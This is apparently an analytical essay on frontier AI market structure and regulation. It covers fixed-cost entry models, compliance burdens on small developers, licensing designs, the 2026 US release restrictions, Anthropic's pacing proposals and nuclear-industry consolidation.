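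The model may overestimate how many firms can enter. If firms sell identical products and compete only on price, the price falls to c, nobody recovers F, and only one firm can survive. The Institute for New Economic Thinking compared the market for AI models to this kind of price war, and some observers found that the leading laboratories barely covered their running costs. Anthropic's 2026 accounts look somewhat better. Nolan reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, so firms do compete on price, but Anthropic has still come close to covering its costs.

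### When firms compete on quality

The formula treats F as given, but AI developers choose how much to spend on a model. The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that when firms can choose how much to spend on quality, they spend more as the market grows, because there are more customers to win with a better product. The extra spending uses up the profits that would otherwise have attracted new firms.

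In the simplest case, F is always the same fraction k of (a − c)²/b. Putting this into the formula gives

n = 1/√k − 1

For a given k, the number of firms a market can support does not depend on its size. If k is 1/36, there is room for five firms whether the market is worth a billion dollars or a trillion.

Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, a large market could support many firms with small shares. In industries where firms advertised heavily, such as breakfast cereals, the biggest firms kept a large share even in the biggest markets. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton extended the theory to research and development.

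Frontier AI seems to fit this account quite well. Training budgets have risen along with revenue, and customers can easily move to a better model. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* describes low switching costs and nearly interchangeable models, which make even a short lead valuable. It also describes AI companies' current efforts to make switching harder, for instance by building their products into customers' operations. Higher switching costs would protect incumbents in a different way. Korinek and Vipra (2025) think economies of scale and scope could eventually lead to natural monopolies, in which one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several.

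Sutton's account doesn't require the number to fall that far, and it allows many small firms to survive beside a few large ones. It is also less convincing if customers want different things, since one developer could specialise in coding and another in video, or if rivals can copy an expensive improvement cheaply. Such copying is a serious possibility, given how closely open-weight models follow closed ones.

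### Entrants, governments and followers

xAI is the best evidence that a newcomer can buy its way in. Founded in 2023, it had the largest known training run within two years. A summary of an earlier version of Korinek and Vipra's paper, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, mentions an entrant that reached the top in 17 months. But xAI has found it harder to stay there. Transformer reports that some people suspect Grok 4 lacked methods that other laboratories had, and xAI had fallen behind by mid-2026. It has also agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. That is a large transfer of computing power from a recent entrant to one of the leaders.

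Investors have been willing to pay for growth in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that much of the nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres was in place before its revenue surged, and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first constraint on the leading developers. This is less encouraging for a start-up, because Anthropic already had billions in annual revenue to show its lenders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it. The share sale proposed in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) would raise another $56–63 billion before fees. A newcomer would need backers who thought it could beat companies with that much cash.

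Governments could ignore the formula, because they can pay F out of taxes without recovering it. A large or very rich state could afford $50 billion a year. Saudi Arabia's state-owned Aramco has already trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, though at a tiny fraction of that cost. Money may not be enough for a country that can't buy the best chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, built with the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7 percent of the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

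Companies that follow the frontier developers are the strongest evidence against relying on cost to keep the number of developers small. Denain and Wu report that Zhipu spent $216 million on research and training compute in the year to mid-2025, and that MiniMax spent $141 million in a similar period. These are about 4 and 3 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Zhipu's figure excludes hardware it owns, and its costs have probably risen since, but by mid-2026 the company was within a year of the frontier.

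Denain and Wu suggest that followers can save on experiments once the leaders have shown what works. If so, followers would probably spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax does, but Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's, so the evidence from these three companies is inconclusive.

Followers also earn much less. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. If the followers' market is a tenth the size of the leaders' and their fixed cost is Zhipu's $216 million instead of OpenAI's $5 billion, a formula that allows five leaders would allow eight followers. The true number could easily be higher, because some of these firms don't need their models to pay for themselves. Alibaba, for example, can use a free model to attract customers to its cloud business.

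### How much of the small number is due to cost

Cost seems to be the main limit on how many developers can train at the largest scale. During 2025, the number of developers with a training run within a factor of ten of the largest known run fell to about five, because most did not or could not match xAI's larger models. This happened before California's law took effect or the European Commission could fine anyone.

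Cost explains less about who leads within that group. Meta and xAI had enough computing power to compete with Anthropic, but their best models trailed Anthropic's in mid-2026. Better methods and researchers probably explain much of the difference. A rich newcomer can buy chips more easily than it can acquire those methods and researchers, so the number of leaders could stay at two or three even if several more companies could afford to join the group.

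Without any rule, it seems reasonable to expect two to nine developers near the frontier over the next few years. The upper end comes from the more optimistic version of the entry calculation and matches the eight or nine developers implied by Kumar and Manning's forecast. One or two large state-funded projects could raise it. The number of followers seems likely to keep growing, so the high cost of building any particular dangerous system might limit that ability to a few developers for only a year or so.

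## Do the rules weigh mainly on smaller entrants?

A safety duty that costs every developer the same amount takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. That could discourage entrants, but American laws exempt smaller companies from most of the expensive duties, and at the frontier the likely cost of compliance is tiny compared with the cost of computing. Compliance costs matter more to developers with budgets in the tens of millions of dollars, who are about a year behind the leaders.

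### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry or a few companies within it turn regulation to their own advantage. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also mainly blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

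If a law makes every developer pay for audits and reports, a company with billions in sales can easily afford them, while a small rival may give up. The large company could then gain more from having fewer rivals than it spends on compliance, which would give it a reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI.

In August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks and other critics by saying that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the amount of computing AI needs.

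California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, fits his description fairly well because of its revenue test. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that lawmakers also responded to opponents' concerns by removing a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, which made compliance cheaper for large developers too.

Anthropic's motives for supporting a rule don't determine how the rule affects competition. A rule could drive out a company's rivals even if the company supports it sincerely, or leave them unharmed even if the company's reasons are selfish.

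Kahn accepts that large companies comply more cheaply, but doubts that this reduces competition much. He notes that San Francisco regulates restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is a little too favorable to regulation, because a city can support thousands of restaurants when each costs far less to open than a frontier model costs to train. His other example, the car industry, is more like frontier AI. It is somewhat concentrated, but he doesn't think regulation is the main reason.

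### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Sacks opened his response the next day by asking whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He granted that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post excerpted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

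On 30 November, Sacks argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs of a proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He said the threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models.

The factor of a hundred is about right, since Grok 4 used 50 times the proposed compute threshold and the long-run trend implies about 250 times by mid-2026.

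Sacks's phrase "most of Silicon Valley" is much harder to defend, at least for this decade. Of the thirteen developers known to have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025, Inflection is the only small company based there. Even 60 developers by the end of 2028, the rough upper guess, would be a small fraction of the Valley's technology companies. But Sacks said "eventually", and his claim is easier to defend over a longer period. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, a final training run of 10^25 FLOP will cost about $1 million in 2033, and a fixed threshold could by then cover a great many start-ups.

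The revenue and spending conditions in Anthropic's June framework would prevent most of that, so Sacks's objection depends on whether the draft bill kept them. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft a "translation" of the framework's ideas into legislative language, which suggests that it did (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But Cimino also said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants, and 24/7 Wall St. describes it simply as classifying models above 10^25 as frontier systems.

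If the conditions are in the draft, the draft would cover only start-ups that had already become very large businesses or raised enough money to spend as much as one. If they are missing, Sacks has identified a real flaw, and Congress could fix it by adding them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with an obvious interest in the matter, already argues for that kind of fix in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*. The firm might still dislike Anthropic's version, which can cover a company based on its research spending alone.

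The yearly review in Anthropic's framework would also help. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it likewise argued that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology develops.

Most of the pressure on Anthropic came from people who thought its draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because it sets no standards for the independent evaluators who would assess developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If he is right, compliance would cost a small developer very little, but the audits would do little for safety. The draft could still cover too many companies, as Sacks fears, even if its requirements are too weak.

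Anthropic promised a revision of its leaked AI safety bill within days. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company found the bill's wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and would rewrite it. Clearer wording would leave states more room to act but would not change which developers the federal rules cover.

### What compliance might cost

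To comply with Anthropic's framework, a covered developer would have to publish a safety framework, certify each year that it had followed it, and issue a risk report at least every six months. It would also have to test its models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, engage an independent evaluator, and regularly try to break into its own systems to find weaknesses.

Only some of these costs are fixed. A risk report takes about as much work at a small company as at a large one, but a company with more models has more to test, and fines would rise with worldwide revenue. The framework ties security to the damage a theft could do, so a small company with a very dangerous model would need nearly the same protection as a large one with a similar model. This is justified on safety grounds, because thieves could do as much harm with either company's model.

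The best-known cost estimates for the EU AI Act cover different duties, those on high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants. Renda and colleagues (2021), in a study supporting the Commission's impact assessment, estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation calculated that a small firm with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40 percent of its profit. The €400,000 is roughly the top set-up figure plus a year's maintenance, so it describes a firm that has no quality management system yet.

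Frontier duties probably cost more, since they require people who can test a model for dangerous abilities. For example, if a developer hires five specialists at $300,000 a year each and pays an outside evaluator $500,000 a year, compliance costs $2 million a year. That is 10 percent of a $20 million annual budget, but only 0.1 percent of a $2 billion one.

The entry formula from the previous section converts these shares into numbers of firms. It makes n + 1 proportional to 1 ÷ √F, where n is the number of firms a market can support and F is each firm's fixed cost. A rule that adds 1 percent to F therefore multiplies n + 1 by

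1 ÷ √1.01 ≈ 0.995

which is a fall of about half a percent. The table below starts from one market with room for eight developers that each spend $20 million, and another with room for five that each spend $2 billion.

| Yearly compliance cost | Share of $20 million | Room for small developers | Share of $2 billion | Room for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.00 | 0% | 5.00 |
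| $200,000 | 1% | 7.96 | 0.01% | 5.00 |
| $2 million | 10% | 7.58 | 0.1% | 5.00 |
| $10 million | 50% | 6.35 | 0.5% | 4.99 |

A small extra cost drives out a developer only if the weakest one was barely breaking even. Fixed costs would have to rise by 44 percent before the market could support only four large developers instead of five. For a developer with fixed costs of $2 billion a year, that means spending $880 million a year on compliance, far more than any plausible estimate for the current rules. But a rule that costs small developers $10 million a year each could drive out one or two of eight.

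A developer with $20 million a year could pay for one training run just above 10^25 FLOP and not much else. California's law would not apply to this developer, which could not afford a run of 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act would apply, because it has no revenue or spending test for models above its threshold. The complaint that the rules weigh mainly on smaller entrants is therefore stronger in Europe than in the United States, where Sacks has been making it.

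### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since May 2018, offers some evidence of how rules affect smaller firms. It restricts how organisations collect and use personal data, and it applies to almost all organisations that handle Europeans' data, including small ones.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Nearly every app could have European users, so it is hard to find an unaffected group for comparison. Other changes at the time, such as Google removing poor apps, could account for part of the fall.

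Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. They recorded the suppliers on more than 27,000 leading websites before and after enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, began. Within a week, websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU. Websites dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones. Concentration among suppliers, measured as the sum of the squares of their market shares, rose by 17 percent, which is equivalent to going from 100 equal-sized firms to about 85. Google and Facebook gained the most relative to other suppliers.

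Much of that effect was temporary. By the end of 2018, the overall number of suppliers per website and overall concentration had returned to about where they started. The effect lasted, however, among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

The GDPR's effect on apps is probably a poor guide to frontier AI. One person can make an app in a few weeks, and many apps earn almost nothing, so a few days of legal work can be enough reason to withdraw one. A developer would not abandon a $500 million training run over that much legal work. A compute threshold also automatically exempts the smallest developers, which the GDPR did not do.

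The finding about suppliers may apply better to AI. Websites were partly responsible for what their suppliers did with personal data, so many kept the suppliers they trusted. A bank or hospital choosing an AI model might similarly prefer a developer that an independent evaluator has assessed. A small developer exempt from audits would save money but have no audit to show customers, so the exemption could work against it. It could hire an evaluator voluntarily, but then it would pay for an audit anyway.

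### Staying below the line

Rules that begin at a certain size can also change how companies behave just below it. Many French labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusual number of firms just under that size and estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

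A compute threshold gives developers a similar incentive to stay below it, and doing so is easier than doing without a fiftieth employee. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could shorten it by 5 percent, lose very little performance and save perhaps $2 million a year. That would reduce the number of covered developers by one without changing how many could build such a model. Epoch AI's compute estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is just below the European threshold, but it is too uncertain to be evidence that DeepSeek aimed to stay under the threshold.

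Companies have much less reason to stay below a revenue threshold. At $500 million in sales, a $2 million cost is 0.4 percent of revenue, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid it.

### Investors and the risk of interruption

Investors may react before a law imposes any costs. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared young technology companies in the EU with American ones. After the GDPR took effect, the European companies had fewer financing rounds and raised less money in each.

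If a law applies only to companies above a revenue threshold, its expected cost to a new company looks small. If a start-up has a 5 percent chance of ever passing $500 million in sales, and compliance would then cost $2 million a year, the expected cost is $100,000 a year. The start-up would pay nothing unless it passed the threshold, and by then it could afford the $2 million. An investor who doubts that the exemption for smaller companies will last would estimate a higher cost.

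For a small developer, the risk that a government will block its only product seems more serious than the burden of paperwork. In June 2026, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By August, Kahn reports, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. A start-up with one model and six months of cash might not survive a similar interruption, and an exemption from routine reports would not protect it. Clear limits on when officials can block a model may therefore help small developers more than lighter paperwork would.

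### Companies that build on other people's models

Many start-ups adapt a model that someone else trained, so a rule on frontier developers applies to them only if modifying a model counts as developing one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as a rough test, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs nearly $5 million at late-2026 prices. Ordinary fine-tuning costs far less.

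California's law counts the compute used to train the original model as well as the compute used to fine-tune it. It would therefore cover a small company that only fine-tunes models if the starting model was already near or above 10^26 operations. The best open-weight models are probably still below that threshold.

A bigger danger for these start-ups is that the original developers stop publishing their weights. If publishing a model brought heavy legal duties, a developer might offer it only as a paid service, and every company that depended on the free weights would have to pay or switch to another model. Amodei told his critics he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with the particular risks they create. The treatment of open weights would probably matter more to most start-ups than whether a compute threshold sits at 10^25 or 10^26.

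## Could a licence hold the number down where a threshold does not?

A licence could hold down the number of frontier developers if governments issued only a few and could stop everyone else from training frontier models. The main American licensing proposals since 2023 would all instead license any developer that met certain standards, so the number would depend on how many companies could meet them.

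### The proposals of 2023

Licensing was first prominently discussed in the US Senate on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a subcommittee on technology and the law. Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces the testimony. According to Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress*, Altman proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could take a licence away. The law firm Pillsbury names four senators, three Democrats and a Republican, who supported the idea of a federal AI agency.

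Altman did not ask for a limit on the number of licences. He told Senator Cory Booker that only a few companies would be able to build the most advanced models anyway. He saw some benefit in that, because regulators would have fewer companies to watch, but he also wanted enough to give customers a choice.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a one-page framework for a law that September. An independent body would have licensed companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have had to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. The framework set no maximum number of licences, and because it covered models for risky uses, it could have applied to many companies far from the frontier.

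Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They discuss licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them, but only for the most dangerous activities and only if other kinds of regulation seem inadequate. They warn that licensing the models of 2023 could have burdened developers out of proportion to the risk. They do not propose limiting the number of licences either.

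### Three designs compared

All three proposals describe quality licences. The alternatives are a quantity-limited licence and a single authorised project with a ban on all others.

| | Quality licence | Quantity-limited licence | Single project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the holders | A regulator, applying set standards | A regulator, by ranking, lottery or auction | One or more governments |
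| What a refused applicant could do | Fix the problem and reapply, or appeal | Wait, buy a licence holder, sue or move abroad | Join the project, move abroad or work in secret |
| Pressure to allow more | To relax the standards | To issue another licence | To permit a second project |
| Developers left near the frontier if only the US adopts it | Up to 9 | 7, with three licences | 5 |

The last row starts from the nine developers that were within a year of the frontier in mid-2026, five of them American and four Chinese. At the same 2 percent risk per developer, the combined risk would be 17 percent for nine developers, 13 percent for seven and 10 percent for five. Even the strictest American design would therefore leave more than half of the risk unless China adopted something similar.

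A quality licence can reduce risk without reducing the number of developers much, since halving the risk of each attempt helps about as much as halving the number of developers. How many developers get a licence depends on how high the regulator sets the standards. If developers had to protect their models against theft by foreign intelligence agencies, perhaps only two or three could qualify. A regulator could also approve very few applications without ever announcing a limit, as American bank regulators did for several years after 2008. The regulator would face the most pressure to grant a licence when a large or popular company failed the tests. In the United States, a refused company could normally ask a court whether the agency had followed the law, but Congress would have to decide when a developer that had passed the tests became entitled to a licence.

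Capping the number of licences makes choosing who gets one much harder, because some qualified applicants have to lose. The US Federal Communications Commission has tried hearings, lotteries and auctions for mobile phone licences. An auction would favour the developer that expected to make the most money, which need not be the safest. Officials could rank applicants by safety instead, but that would give them a lot of discretion over some of the most valuable companies in the world.

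The entry formula gives some idea of how valuable such a licence could be. Suppose a market has room for five developers, each with fixed costs of $2 billion a year. If the government licensed only three, each would make a profit of $2.5 billion a year. A fourth licence would earn its holder $880 million a year but cost the other three a combined $4.9 billion a year. Excluded developers and their customers would press for more licences, and the holders would have a great deal of money to spend on resisting them.

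A limit also matters less if companies can get around it. New York taxi medallions sold for more than $1 million each in 2014, then lost most of their value as passengers moved to app-based cars that did not need one. A limit on the number of developers training models with more than 10^26 operations could fail similarly if others learned to match frontier models with less compute.

If only one project is authorised, n in the risk formula is 1 only if the ban on other projects works. Suppose the authorised project has a 2 percent chance of disaster, and one secret, less careful rival has a 10 percent chance. The combined risk is 11.8 percent, slightly more than for five open developers at 2 percent each. The authorised project could also make many critical attempts itself. Governments would have to choose who ran it, and any government left out would have a strong reason to start another.

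### The American restrictions of 2026

In June 2026, the US government began to control the release of frontier models without a licensing law. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, as Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. It also told them to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review.

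The review could last up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. A participant in the forum discussion *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* thought the order was a step towards model licensing, and objected to the secrecy because most staff at AI laboratories lack the security clearance to see how the system works.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing national security concerns it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The models were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July.

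OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration had used an export-control order for one company and a request for the other.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this is licensing in practice, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* made much the same argument in June 2026. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees and adds that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

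The argument is convincing for releases. A company that expects officials to block its product unless they approve it will ask for approval, whatever the process is called. But a developer applying for an ordinary licence can read the standards and can usually challenge a refusal. Here the central test was classified, and Anthropic lost access to its market after it had released a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst version of a licensing regime, and suggests that the administration was partly punishing a company it had been feuding with.

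So far the restrictions seem to have changed when and to whom companies release frontier models, but not who develops them. Neither action stopped a company from training models, and the number of developers, n in the risk formula, stayed the same. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its two best models, yet a later version, Claude Fable 5.2, was the leading closed model in December.

Longer restrictions could affect the number of developers indirectly. While a stronger model is unavailable, other developers can't learn from its outputs, so some might fall further behind. Officials with this much discretion could also damage one company repeatedly and spare its rivals. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes broad executive discretion as the administration's preferred way of governing, and Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a series of interventions in individual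 companies without clear rules. If the number of developers fell this way, those remaining might be the best connected rather than the most careful.

### What Amodei proposed in November

In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a more formal version of some of these powers in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model after independent tests, but the power would cover only deployment.

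In late November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would cover the training of models as well as their release. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block the training or release of a model that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

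Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a run even without an imminent danger. That power would go further than the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. But it looks more like a veto than a licence. Although a developer would have to assess the risks before starting a run, it does not appear to need an agency's approval for each one. If an agency used its veto often enough, the two would differ little in practice.

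In September, Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies use for research on new capabilities. Parekh reports that he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. A developer whose model was blocked could continue once its safety measures were adequate, and any number of developers could do the same. Among the three designs, this is a quality standard applied to each model.

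The outline would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, and has separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

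Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days almost worthless. He calculates that if it takes six more generations of models to reach one that nobody can stop, the waits would add only 84 days. The same calculation for the proposed law gives 360 to 540 days (about 12 to 18 months). Both figures are generous because they assume no progress during a wait, even though developers could keep working with their older models.

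### Speed or number?

Amodei's stated aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his September essay, is for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The November essay assumes that a sizable number of actors will be able to build powerful AI. It also rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, an assumption built into the formula, which holds p constant. Amodei wants to lower p, and the proposals set no maximum for n.

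Slower development would reduce the number of critical attempts in a given period. Suppose five developers would each make one attempt every four months, for a total of 30 in two years. If the waiting period lengthened the gap to six months, they would make 20. If each attempt carried an independent 2 percent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in those two years would fall from 45 to 33 percent. But the other ten attempts would come later, so the delay lowers the eventual risk only if developers or governments use the time to make each attempt safer.

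The speed limit might even increase the number of developers near the frontier. Parekh notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near it. A follower could therefore keep training at full speed while the leaders waited, and could use the delay to catch up. The best open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026, roughly the length of one proposed wait. An American law would also slow an American follower once it caught up, but probably couldn't slow a Chinese one, which helps explain why Amodei pairs the proposals with tighter controls on chip exports.

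The safety and security standards would work in the opposite direction. A start-up would avoid most of the cost until it approached the frontier, when it would have to protect its models and satisfy outside evaluators much as the leaders do. Some might stop just short of that point. It is hard to say how many without actual thresholds, and Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows how pacing would work. I think these opposing effects would probably change the number of developers a little and the speed of development more.

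States could still add a stricter licence if federal law allowed it. Amodei thinks a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The FRONTIER Act would probably prevent states from requiring a training licence on safety grounds. Under Amodei's approach, California could require one and limit how many it issued, but a developer could then train its models in another state.

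## Did licensing keep the number of firms small in nuclear power, banking and pharmaceuticals?

Licensing alone did not keep the number of firms small in any of these three American industries. Nuclear operators and banks both need a government licence, but no law limits how many firms can hold one. About 20 companies operate reactors, and about 4,000 banks take deposits. Strict standards probably reduced the number of companies introducing new drugs in the 1960s, and they may have helped to nearly stop the founding of new banks after 2008. The clearest case of a law limiting numbers is the New York taxi medallion, which the city issues only in a set quantity. Yet the total number of cars for hire in the city rose steeply once passengers had another way to hire one.

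### Nuclear power

To run a reactor, a company must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the reactor's design, site and emergency plans are safe and that the company has enough money and expertise. Federal law reserved reactors for the government until 1954, so this quality licence originally let private companies into the industry.

Few companies have ever made large reactors. Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox supplied nearly all the large reactors that American utilities ordered in the 1960s and 1970s. Smaller makers such as Allis-Chalmers and General Atomics built a few early plants, then left the business. By 2000, Babcock & Wilcox had stopped selling large reactors and Westinghouse had absorbed Combustion Engineering's reactor business, so only Westinghouse and General Electric remained of the four.

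The reactor makers left the market mainly because they ran out of customers. Utilities ordered 259 reactors and cancelled 124 of them. The last orders for decades came in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. Growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a plant that took ten years to build.

The government issued construction permits for 177 reactors, but only 132 received a full-power licence, so utilities abandoned about 45 after getting permission to build them.

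Licensing could still have made reactors more expensive, since regulators often changed safety requirements during construction. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules caused some of that extra work, but so did poor planning and falling productivity on building sites. Licensing therefore accounts for part of the high costs, though nobody has measured precisely how much.

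A second wave of applications shows more clearly that obstacles other than licensing kept reactors from being built. Between 2007 and 2009, the NRC received applications for 26 new reactors. It eventually licensed 14 large ones, but companies finished only two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which together cost more than $30 billion. The other 12 had licences but never ran. Cheap natural gas had made most of them unattractive, and construction of two in South Carolina stopped halfway through in 2017.

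### Why the number of reactor operators halved

The number of companies operating American reactors has fallen by about half since 1999, mainly because regulation was loosened. *Owners of Nuclear Power Plants* (Reid and White, 2000) lists the operator of every American plant as of November 1999, and about 40 of those companies had working reactors. A table from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, shows 21 companies running 93 reactors in 2023. One of them, Energy Harbor, has since become part of another, Vistra. That leaves 20, or 21 counting Holtec, which took over the closed Palisades plant in Michigan to dismantle it and then decided to restart it.

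For four decades, almost every US reactor belonged to a regulated utility with a local monopoly. The utility could recover its costs from customers whether or not the reactor ran well, and few utilities owned more than one or two reactors. In the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition and encouraged utilities to sell their plants. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) reports that almost half of the country's 103 reactors went to independent power companies, and that the three largest owners came to control a third of all nuclear capacity.

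According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Table 2. Comparison of potential utility rankings by ownership of generating capacity*, the combined capacity of the three largest owners rose 45 percent, from 20,650 megawatts at the end of 1999 to 30,022 megawatts by November 2001.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to approve each licence transfer, but it did not set out to reduce the number of operators. Its *Preliminary Impact Assessment of Nuclear Industry Consolidation on NRC Oversight* (2001) attributes the consolidation to economic deregulation. State regulators sometimes kept the number higher by blocking sales and mergers. The World Nuclear Association's *Power Plant Purchases, Mergers and Management Rationalisation* describes how Vermont's regulators stopped one sale in the early 2000s and New Jersey later rejected a merger between Exelon, the largest operator, and another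 nuclear owner.

Some people expected the number of reactor owners to fall much further. Thomas (2000), in *Further consolidation forecast for nuclear industry*, quotes a consultant on reactor sales who expected five or six companies to end up owning the whole fleet. This did not happen, partly because many states, especially in the South, kept the old system of regulated utilities, which had little reason to sell their reactors.

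The number of operators fell by half, but the number of reactors fell by only about a tenth, from 104 to 93. If each reactor carries its own risk of an accident, the total risk depends mostly on the number of reactors and how well their operators run them. The same would be true in AI if a few developers bought their rivals and kept making as many critical attempts.

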